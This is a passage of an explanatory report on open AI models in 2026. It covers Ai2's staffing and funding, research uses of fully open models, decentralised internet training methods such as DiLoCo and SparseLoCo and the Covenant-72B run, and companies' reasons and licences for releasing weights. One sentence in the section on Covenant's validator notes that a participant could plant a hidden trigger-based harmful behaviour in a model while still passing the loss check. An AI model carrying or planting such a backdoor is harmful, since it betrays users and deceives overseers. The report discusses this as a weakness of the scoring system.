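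Yet compute for the final run can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, came out nine months before Apertus and was much stronger, though it took roughly half as much computation. DeepSeek had a better training recipe, and finding a good one takes many experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. At BigScience, the final run accounted for only about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing. A public project may lack the chips to try many ideas at once, as a well-equipped company can, and may have to settle for the first one that works.

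The groups also accept restrictions that companies often avoid. They try to use text they can publish or at least describe, and the Apertus team removed pages whose owners had objected. It isn't clear how much these restrictions reduce performance, since no one has trained the same model with and without all of them.

Slow decisions are another problem. While BLOOM was training, new research showed that large models should be trained on far more text, usually read as about 20 tokens per weight, when BLOOM had about two. BigScience had already built its dataset and planned its supercomputer time, so it could only repeat some of the text, adding 25 billion tokens to the original 341 billion. Companies made the same mistake with their models of that period but could correct it in the next ones, while BigScience disbanded.

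A permanent institute avoids that outcome but can still be slow. Lambert writes that Ai2 had been doing similar work before reasoning models became popular, yet reacted to them too slowly. The team hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November. Some of the delay was worthwhile because the team took an unexpected chance to train a larger model.

### Ai2's money and staff in 2026

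Ai2 has had the most stable funding of these groups, but it still lost many of its leading researchers in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. GeekWire reported that he wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money.

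By mid-May at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft's superintelligence team. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*, they included the core of the Olmo effort. Few people have led the training of a large model, and Ai2 had lost several of them at once. An Ai2 spokesperson called this "a small number of departures", which is true as a share of its 200 employees. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that a change in funding had contributed. Ai2's main backer had stopped giving it an overall annual budget and now asked it to submit proposals.

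Lambert left in 2026 too. He argues that money and the fear of missing out are drawing scientists into companies, including some who would once have become professors. He doesn't blame them, and says he came close to doing the same. He planned to keep working on open models elsewhere.

Ai2 has also gained resources. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are providing $152 million over five years for open AI infrastructure, including $77 million from Nvidia, and a new cluster began operating in May. The funding averages about $30 million a year, a lot for a research institute but very little compared with the billions Hilf was worried about. Iz Beltagy, an original member of the Olmo team and a major contributor to BLOOM, came back to lead Olmo research. In October, Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models more efficiently. BigScience had ruled out such models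 in 2022 because it could find no widely used software for training them on GPUs at that scale.

Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in Ai2 (2026) that the institute would concentrate on longer-term research, including how models behave and how they can help scientists. Lambert would like Ai2 to stay as ambitious as possible about influencing cutting-edge AI. The two aims are partly compatible, but both need the same chips and scarce researchers.

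### What researchers can do with a fully open model

Open weights alone let researchers study only the finished model. If they also have the training data and intermediate checkpoints, they can find out when the model first answered a question correctly and check what data it had been trained on by then. They can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the next batch of data and resume training, which gives much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing two finished models from different companies.

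EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, for this kind of work. It trained every model on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. According to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), Pythia became one of the most widely used families of its kind, and researchers have used it to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities. The models now perform very poorly by commercial standards, but that matters little for many of these experiments.

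Olmo has served a similar purpose with more recent methods. Yuan He, formerly a researcher at Oxford, studied why a model may recognise a fact stated in one order but not in reverse, and traced this to how often the names involved appeared in the training text. He says the work was possible because Olmo was fully open. Ai2 points to other outside research that found unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Lambert says he met many graduate students at a leading university who were building on Olmo, and he thinks of Ai2's best work as infrastructure for other people's research.

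Marin's public records also let outsiders check its predictions. Researchers often claim they can predict the results of a large training run from small ones, but outsiders usually hear the prediction after the result. In spring 2026 Marin published its prediction before training the 129-billion-weight model, so it could not have hidden a bad forecast. It predicted a loss of 2.252, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the model's loss was lower than forecast. One good forecast doesn't prove the method works in general.

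Companies could publish checkpoints and data too, if they were willing to reveal their secrets and take on the copyright risk. Storing it all also costs money. A single checkpoint of a 32-billion-weight model takes about 64 gigabytes, and a long training run may produce hundreds. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's free storage on the Hub to nearly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes (Ai2, 2026).

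Being far behind the frontier does limit this research. A finding about a small model from 2023 may not hold for a much larger one trained differently. Ai2 made the same point about Pythia in November 2026 when it released Olmicro, five models of up to 2.7 billion weights with a more modern design. Small models can be updated cheaply, but post-training is harder to keep up with. Lambert thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further behind. Much of what a current model does as an agent depends on that stage, so researchers studying the origins of this behaviour have less and less open, up-to-date material to work with.

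For narrower purposes, a fully open model can already be good enough. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, wanted a program that sorts search results by relevance. They pre-trained their own model on public text, where most researchers would start from a company's open-weight model, and used only a handful of GPUs for most of their experiments. Their model was competitive with published alternatives built on open-weight models. The team wants every step from dataset to finished weights to be public, though it accepts standard datasets as starting points without tracing all their authors. It plans to build other parts of an AI search system the same way, and does not intend to compete with frontier companies on coding or general reasoning.

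## Can strangers train one large model over the internet?

BigScience, Ai2 and Marin all trained their models in data centres. A few companies are trying instead to have people in different places connect their chips over the internet and train one model together. By March 2026 this had produced Covenant-72B, a usable model with 72 billion weights, though it was only about as good as a model Meta had released in 2023.

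Training one large model over the internet is hard because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow connections. Letting anyone join makes it harder, because some participants will make mistakes or cheat, especially when the project pays them.

### The bandwidth problem

Most large training runs use some form of data parallelism. In the simplest version, each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. At every step, the machines average their gradients and all make the same small change to their weights, so their copies stay identical.

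The gradient contains one number for every weight. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, so at 32 bits each, every machine would have to send 291 gigabytes per step. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) assume in *Covenant-72B* that participants can upload at up to 110 megabits a second. At that speed, one upload would take nearly six hours, and training takes many thousands of steps. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections.

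### DiLoCo

The usual answer is to exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works in rounds:

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each participant trains its own copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Participant r ends up with the weights θᵣ.
3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because it plays the part of a gradient but sums up many steps: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
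4. The participants share their pseudo-gradients, and an "outer optimiser" combines them into one update. With R participants, the simplest version is θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R, where α sets the size of the update.
5. Everyone starts the next round from θ_new.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If α is 1, the new weight is 0.92, the average of the two participants' values. DiLoCo's original outer optimiser also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' updates.

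With H at 500, participants communicate 500 times less often, and DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in quality. The loss occurs because the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't give the same result as training them together. It grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

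In 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines with eight chips each. The company chose who could take part. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, so they were training about 82% of the time.

### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

Covenant-72B was seven times larger, so sending whole pseudo-gradients would have been much slower. Its organiser, the company Covenant AI, used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that shrinks the messages as well as sending fewer of them. Each participant, or "peer", trained for 30 steps and then compressed its pseudo-gradient.

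The software divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept only the 64 largest in each block, regardless of sign. It then rounded each of those to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits to store, and used another 12 bits to tell the other peers where in the block the number belonged. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, most of them for positions, compared with 131,072 bits uncompressed, which is a 146-fold reduction.

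Throwing away over 98% of the numbers would do a lot of damage if they were lost for good. SparseLoCo avoids this with error feedback. Each peer keeps a running record, e, of whatever it has not sent, and adds most of it back in the next round:

message = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

new e = β × e + Δ − message

Top-k picks the largest entries, Q rounds them, and β, which was 0.95 here, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 every round, but only values above 1 are large enough to send. The accumulated value goes from 0.3 to about 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the peer sends it in the fourth round. Small but consistent changes are sent late, while changes that keep reversing mostly cancel out.

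The savings from less frequent exchanges and smaller messages multiply. For 30 steps of training, each peer would have to upload:

| Method | Data per peer | Time at 110 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 8.7 terabytes | 7.3 days |
| DiLoCo without compression | 291 gigabytes | 5.9 hours |
| SparseLoCo | 2 gigabytes | 2.4 minutes |

Lidin and colleagues report that peers computed for 20 minutes in each round and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time (20 / 21.17 minutes).

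That 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes more than twice as long. Each peer also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second. At those speeds, the chips would have been busy between 60% and 70% of the time. Compression made the run practical even if the slower times are right, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in mega*bytes* a second, but then the peers would have had much faster connections than most homes do.

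### Checking the work of strangers

The INTELLECT-1 project dealt with trust by vetting its participants. The company Nous Research did the same on Psyche, the network it built, for its 40-billion-weight model Consilience. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, which ran on Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI-related work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each with its own task and rules, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3.

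Paying strangers gives them a reason to cheat. The easiest way is to skip the training and submit random numbers, or to copy someone else's update. A scoring system called Gauntlet was meant to catch this. Peers uploaded their compressed updates to online storage, where a program called a validator examined them:

- It ran quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer was still active and had the current version of the model.
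- For a random selection of peers, it measured the model's loss on a little text, applied the peer's update, and measured the loss again. A useful update should reduce the loss.
- It repeated this test on text it had assigned to that peer and on other text. An honest peer's update should help more with the text the peer trained on. If it helped more with the other text, the peer got a negative score, since it had probably copied its update or trained on something else.
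- It kept a long-term ranking, so one lucky or unlucky test had little effect.

The validator then chose up to 20 updates for the round, and every peer downloaded and combined them. The software rescaled the updates by their typical size so that no peer could dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. The organisers kept spare peers available to replace any that dropped out, so a peer whose update was not accepted was not necessarily cheating.

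Gauntlet needs little computing because it tests whether a peer's update helps and doesn't repeat the peer's work. But it tests only how well the model predicts ordinary text, so someone might be able to plant a hidden behaviour, such as a harmful response to a rare phrase, while still improving the loss. Open projects do get attacked. In June 2025, Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor, opened a run for a 15-billion-weight model to the public. Its co-founder Steffen Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks.

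### Who took part?

At least 70 different peers contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, with no more than 20 contributing to any one update. Lidin and colleagues got the figure of 70 by counting account numbers on Bittensor's blockchain, a public ledger. Account numbers can change hands, so the true number of peers may be higher.

Nobody needed permission to join the run, but each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, because it had to hold and train the entire model. Cruz estimates that renting such a machine in mid-2026 costs about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. He has a competing product to promote, but his conclusion that "almost no one can join" is hard to dispute.

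Even with payment, fewer peers turned up than planned, so the organisers had to extend the training schedule partway through. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the team's own progress report, gives a launch date of 12 September 2025 and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. The finished model was trained on about 1.1 trillion.

### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained over the internet, and two trained in data centres. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. All three are multiple-choice, and scores are percentages.

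| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet, vetted peers | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | internet, vetted peers | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet, open to all | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
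| Llama 2 70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is far ahead of the two earlier internet-trained models. Consilience does no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B has mixed results against the data-centre models, which is respectable for a model trained on less text.

This comparison doesn't show that training over the internet preserves quality, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes. A short final stage of training on better data, including instructions, code and mathematics, raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. A proper test would train the same model on the same data both over the internet and in a data center. The researchers mention small experiments of this kind that went well, but a second run with 72 billion weights would be expensive.

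The data-centre models are also old; Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B is a model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

### How far is this from the frontier?

By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³, operations. That is slightly more than BLOOM in 2022 and less than half of Olmo 3's main run. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still training at the time, is in the same range. Clark notes that it used about 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands.

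Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest projects training models over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect strangers to train one large model over the internet this decade. It thinks the technical problems are solvable, since developers could combine several methods of saving bandwidth that they have mostly used separately. The harder part is getting enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 needed. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support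 a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

The upper end of that range seems optimistic. Bitcoin mining machines have few other uses, but the owner of an AI chip can rent it to any AI company. A training network therefore has to pay at least as much as those companies would, or settle for chips they don't want. Growth may also have slowed. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. Growth of 20 times a year would have meant about 40 times. Two runs are not enough to establish a new trend.

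A single donor can also provide more compute than all of Covenant's peers did together. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife had given Marin the compute for its largest model yet. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and was to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant-72B's total.

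Even so, internet training could matter to governments, because many proposals for regulating AI rely on monitoring large data centres, which are easy to find. Epoch AI points out that such rules would not reach models trained on scattered machines. Scattered training might also make control of compute less concentrated, depending on who can afford to take part.

### Training on ordinary graphics cards

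To include people with a single graphics card, a project has to split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few of the model's layers, runs them and passes the intermediate results to the next machine. No machine needs room for the whole model, but the machines have to exchange data constantly.

Pluralis Research has come closest to training with hobbyists. It trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world, some with connections of only 80 megabits a second. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that passing the results for one stretch of text from one layer to the next would normally take 5 seconds at 100 megabits a second, and about three minutes across the whole model. Training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis changed the model's design so that these results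 take up about a hundredth of the space, which cut the 5 seconds to 0.05.

The cards also varied in speed, and their owners could disconnect at any moment. At times a machine could average its results with only 10% of the others holding the same layers. Pluralis let training continue and periodically averaged some of the weights to correct the resulting differences. Its software built on an open-source library from earlier experiments in volunteer training, HiveMind, which Snewin calls critical. The project had only weak protection against cheating, because it checked that participants were running the right code but did not yet check their results.

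Macrocosmos also uses pipeline parallelism in its system, IOTA, which it built after running a contest on Bittensor in which people trained whole models separately. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that everyone in that contest needed a machine big enough for the entire model, and that winner-takes-all payments encouraged people to keep good models to themselves.

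In 2026 Macrocosmos used IOTA to start training Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights, on 48 separate A100 chips. Cruz describes it as the largest language-model pre-training run yet over the open internet, which is true only of the model's size. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. At 9,000 tokens a second, Orion would have needed seven years to reach 20 tokens per weight, the usual rule of thumb for training. The chips were in five American data centres with fast connections, and outsiders could not join.

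Orion was still a useful test of the technology. While training, it ran at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect from the same chips in one building, and each chip cost as little as $1.25 an hour. He compares the $20 an hour for 16 of these chips, enough for one copy of the model, with $50 an hour for a Covenant peer. This fairly compares the price of joining, but a Covenant peer's eight newer chips can do over three times as much calculation.

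Other announcements of very large models also describe tests of this kind. The company 0G acknowledges that DiLoCoX trained a model with 107 billion weights for only 4,000 steps, on a small dataset and over a simulated connection. TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training* calls a test on a model with 176 billion weights a "feasibility proof".

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better than pre-training does. Much of the work is having the model attempt problems, which machines can do separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. They send back text instead of gradients. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights. The machines attempting problems did four times as much computing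 as those updating the weights. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger successor.

### The quarrel over Bittensor and the trillion-weight model

In April 2026, a month after Covenant-72B came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off Covenant's income from the network and taking away its moderation rights. Unchained reported that Dare also accused Steeves of selling large amounts of TAO to put pressure on the company, and of controlling the three-part body that governs the network. The price of TAO fell by more than 15%.

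Steeves denied that he could suspend a subnet's payments, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported the next day. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, a trade-press article that clearly took Steeves's side, said Covenant had "dumped $10 million" on the community as it left. It also quoted him warning people not to buy the subnet's token while Dare still held the owner's key.

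It isn't clear who was right about the payments. But the dispute shows that a run can accept chips from anyone and still leave a few people in charge of the money and the rules. Dare's key gave him special power over the subnet, whether or not Steeves had the powers Dare described. Within weeks, people on the network were discussing a proposal to prevent hostile takeovers of subnets, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. The dispute also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a model that dozens of anonymous peers helped to train.

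Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days and promised much larger models. He said Covenant had needed the subnet's entire existence to reach 72 billion weights, and "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the trillion-parameter run would begin in mid-to-late May.

Teutonic holds a contest instead of combining updates from many peers. Anyone can download the current best model, the "king", and train it further using any method and data. If the new version predicts a set of test passages better than the king by a clear enough margin, it becomes the new king. In April, the reigning king's owner received all of the subnet's payments. Steeves argued that Covenant's system, which he said he had originally designed, forced everyone to use the same hardware and left little room for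 clever ideas.

The contest avoids the bandwidth problem because participants exchange only finished models, but it doesn't pool their chips. Each challenger must be able to train the whole model alone, so only people with enough hardware to train a trillion-weight model could enter a contest of that size. Most of the work is also wasted, because a losing challenger contributes nothing to the next version. The payment scheme looks a lot like the one Macrocosmos had already given up.

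By August 2026 the contest had produced a model with 8.6 billion weights. Its page on the Hub, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports 2,163 matches over 70 days, of which challengers won 203. It lists the model's MMLU score as 75.3, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, a model more than eight times its size. The page also says that nobody has independently reproduced the scores. It doesn't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for the test questions. The tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, is missing from the page, and the model can't be used without it.

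The trillion-weight model does not appear to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to it is a model with 110 billion weights, which greyAll's undated Hub page, *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, presents as the starting point for Teutonic's next contest. The page is on a personal account and says the weights are still random numbers.

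## Why do companies give away model weights?

Companies made nearly all of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. These models cost far more to train than Olmo 3, and once the weights are public, competitors can sell access to them. Companies that publish weights make money in different ways, so they gain different things from publishing. They rarely explain their commercial reasons, but what they sell and what they keep closed are good clues.

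### What a free model can earn

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Nvidia is the simplest case, because it sells chips and everyone who runs a model needs them. NVIDIA (2026) lets people use its models commercially and distribute altered versions, and claims no ownership of the models' output. The licence doesn't mention chip sales, but they are an obvious reason for such generous terms.

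AMD, a smaller chipmaker, has published small models trained on its own chips, which helps show customers that they don't need Nvidia's. Open weights from other companies also help AMD because its engineers can tune software for them without asking permission. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that custom code made the model 3% faster overall on one of AMD's chips. It also shows the model running on two linked Apple desktop computers, which is good publicity for Apple.

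Alibaba sells cloud computing and publishes the Qwen models. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy in the United States and China, Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. Developers get used to Qwen through the free models, and some may later pay for the advanced one. Alibaba also benefits when outsiders write tools and guides for Qwen, because these make the next Qwen model easier to adopt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that ByteDance adapted Qwen to write video captions and that DeepSeek used it to make a smaller version of R1. Alibaba could study both results for free.

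For a young company, a good free model is also advertising. Luong argues that popular open models help new firms attract staff, investors and customers. DeepSeek was little known to the public before R1. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says that R1 led Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history. This kind of fame plausibly helps with hiring, since researchers like others to see and use their work, but the effect is hard to measure.

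Moonshot's change of strategy is better evidence. Its first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected says the response was so poor that the company decided to open later ones. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, a month after it released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). By July the figure was above $200 million, and Moonshot had raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The models also got much better over this period, so openness can't explain all of this growth.

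Open weights also help companies win customers who don't trust them with data. An American firm may not want to send its documents to a server in Beijing, but it can run Kimi on its own machines. Similar reasoning may explain why OpenAI released gpt-oss, though this is an inference. OpenAI sells access to stronger models, so it risks losing some sales to the free gpt-oss models. But a hospital that cannot send records to an outside service would not have bought that access. With gpt-oss, it can use an American model instead of a Chinese one, and it may buy other things from OpenAI later.

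### Meta's changes of mind

Meta makes most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. If better AI makes those services more attractive, Meta gains when good models are cheap, whoever builds them. Its Llama models fit this explanation well. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, even as rivals earned more by selling access to their own models. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favour of open models. In extracts collected by AI for Less Suffering, he points to Amazon, Databricks and Nvidia, which were all launching services to help developers adapt Llama.

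Zuckerberg also argued that the field was so competitive that opening any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). This argument is most convincing for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them, because a company with a clear lead would be giving away more.

Meta expected to take the lead in 2025, but Llama 4 went badly. *Life After Llama* reports that critics alleged the model's training data contained answers to test questions. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*).

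In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which worried developers who had built on Llama. In July it launched a paid tier for developers with Muse Spark 1.1 (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). It changed direction again on 10 August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

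Zuckerberg gave a political reason in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day. He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising, so the complement explanation is other people's inference. Meta may have had other motives. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and to reassure investors. Zuckerberg was also asking Washington to remove what he saw as hurdles for American open models, and a company that releases such models can more easily make that request.

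Meta's next few releases are better evidence of its priorities than the essay is. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert places behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. A few days later, on 15 October, it released Muse Spark Open.

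Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta built Muse Spark Open from Muse Spark 1.2, its August model, with extra safety training. By then Meta had released two newer models. Meta announced that it wanted everyone to have "access to the best models", but it kept its own best model closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance.

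Meta seems to open models when it gives up little by doing so. The first Muse Spark fits this pattern less well, because Meta kept it closed while the company was still trying to catch up. Meta may already have been planning to sell access, which it began doing three months later. It also values the data it gets from hosting a model. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a cheaper tier for customers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers. Meta gets none of this data from people who run downloaded weights.

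### The Muse Spark Open licence

Now that Meta sells access to its models, any cloud company that hosts one of its free models competes with it. Meta's new licence, the Muse Model License, is free for most other users. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software, and companies can use it internally.

Reports differ on which hosts must pay. Riley says a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had gross revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a *month* across the whole business. A host with revenue of $60 million a year would need an agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's. Riley's version closely matches the hosting clause in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. That licence also has a threshold of $20 million a month, but for displaying the model's name, which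 might explain the confusion. The big cloud companies are far above either figure, but a smaller host would need to go by the licence itself.

The other main terms apply to more people:

- Products built on the model must display a label. Riley gives the wording as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse". Meta had a similar rule for Llama, and Lambert says almost no one follows such rules.
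- Users must accept a policy that rules out some uses, including military ones and critical infrastructure. This alone means the model is not open source under the OSI's definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.
- Lambert says the terms also cover the model's outputs and derivatives. Suppose a company has Muse Spark Open write 50,000 practice problems and trains its own model on them. It isn't clear whether the company can do this safely, or whether it would then have to label its own model.

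The problem with outputs isn't unique to Meta. When Moonshot released Kimi K2, Duan (2025) asked an open-source licensing mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, whether the model's terms would apply to someone who used it only to clean a dataset for training another model.

Lambert expects many people to ignore Meta's terms, which no court has tested, and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He still thinks the licence could hold the model back, and that companies trying to win back users take an unnecessary risk by writing their own licences. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, according to a copy of its documentation that arpecious posted in *Optime 30B*.

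### Moonshot's share of the revenue

Moonshot introduced its hosting clause almost three months before Meta did. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the change. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had the permissive MIT licence with one added requirement, that very large products display the model's name. Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has a new licence that goes further.

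Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, settings or training data. A company in that business needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for *any* commercial purpose if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue, from any source, over any 12 months. On a literal reading, that would include using K3 for a shopping assistant on the company's own website. Internal use and use through Moonshot or its certified partners are exempt. A software company that builds K3 into a finished product generally doesn't count as offering Model as a Service. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

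| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 License | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | free | agreement needed above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | agreement needed above $20 million; reports differ on the period |
| Credit | keep the legal notices | also show "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | show a "Built with" label |
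| Forbidden uses | none | unlawful ones | those listed in Meta's policy |
| Outputs | no terms | no separate restrictions, but sharing outputs with others is not "internal use" | the licence's terms also apply, according to Lambert |

Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August and was asking for up to 30% of their K3 revenue. At Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50 per million. The cloud companies would also supply the chips, which Moonshot is so short of that it had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed similar deals with smaller platforms, and that analysts expect few users to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights themselves. Many people who want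 K3 will therefore have to get it from Moonshot or from a host that pays Moonshot.

The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host would count the tokens it owes money on, so both sides need to trust the counting method. Contracts also carry political risk. Interconnected argues that the US government could block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than a download, which courts might treat as a transfer of information.

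### Luong's two loops

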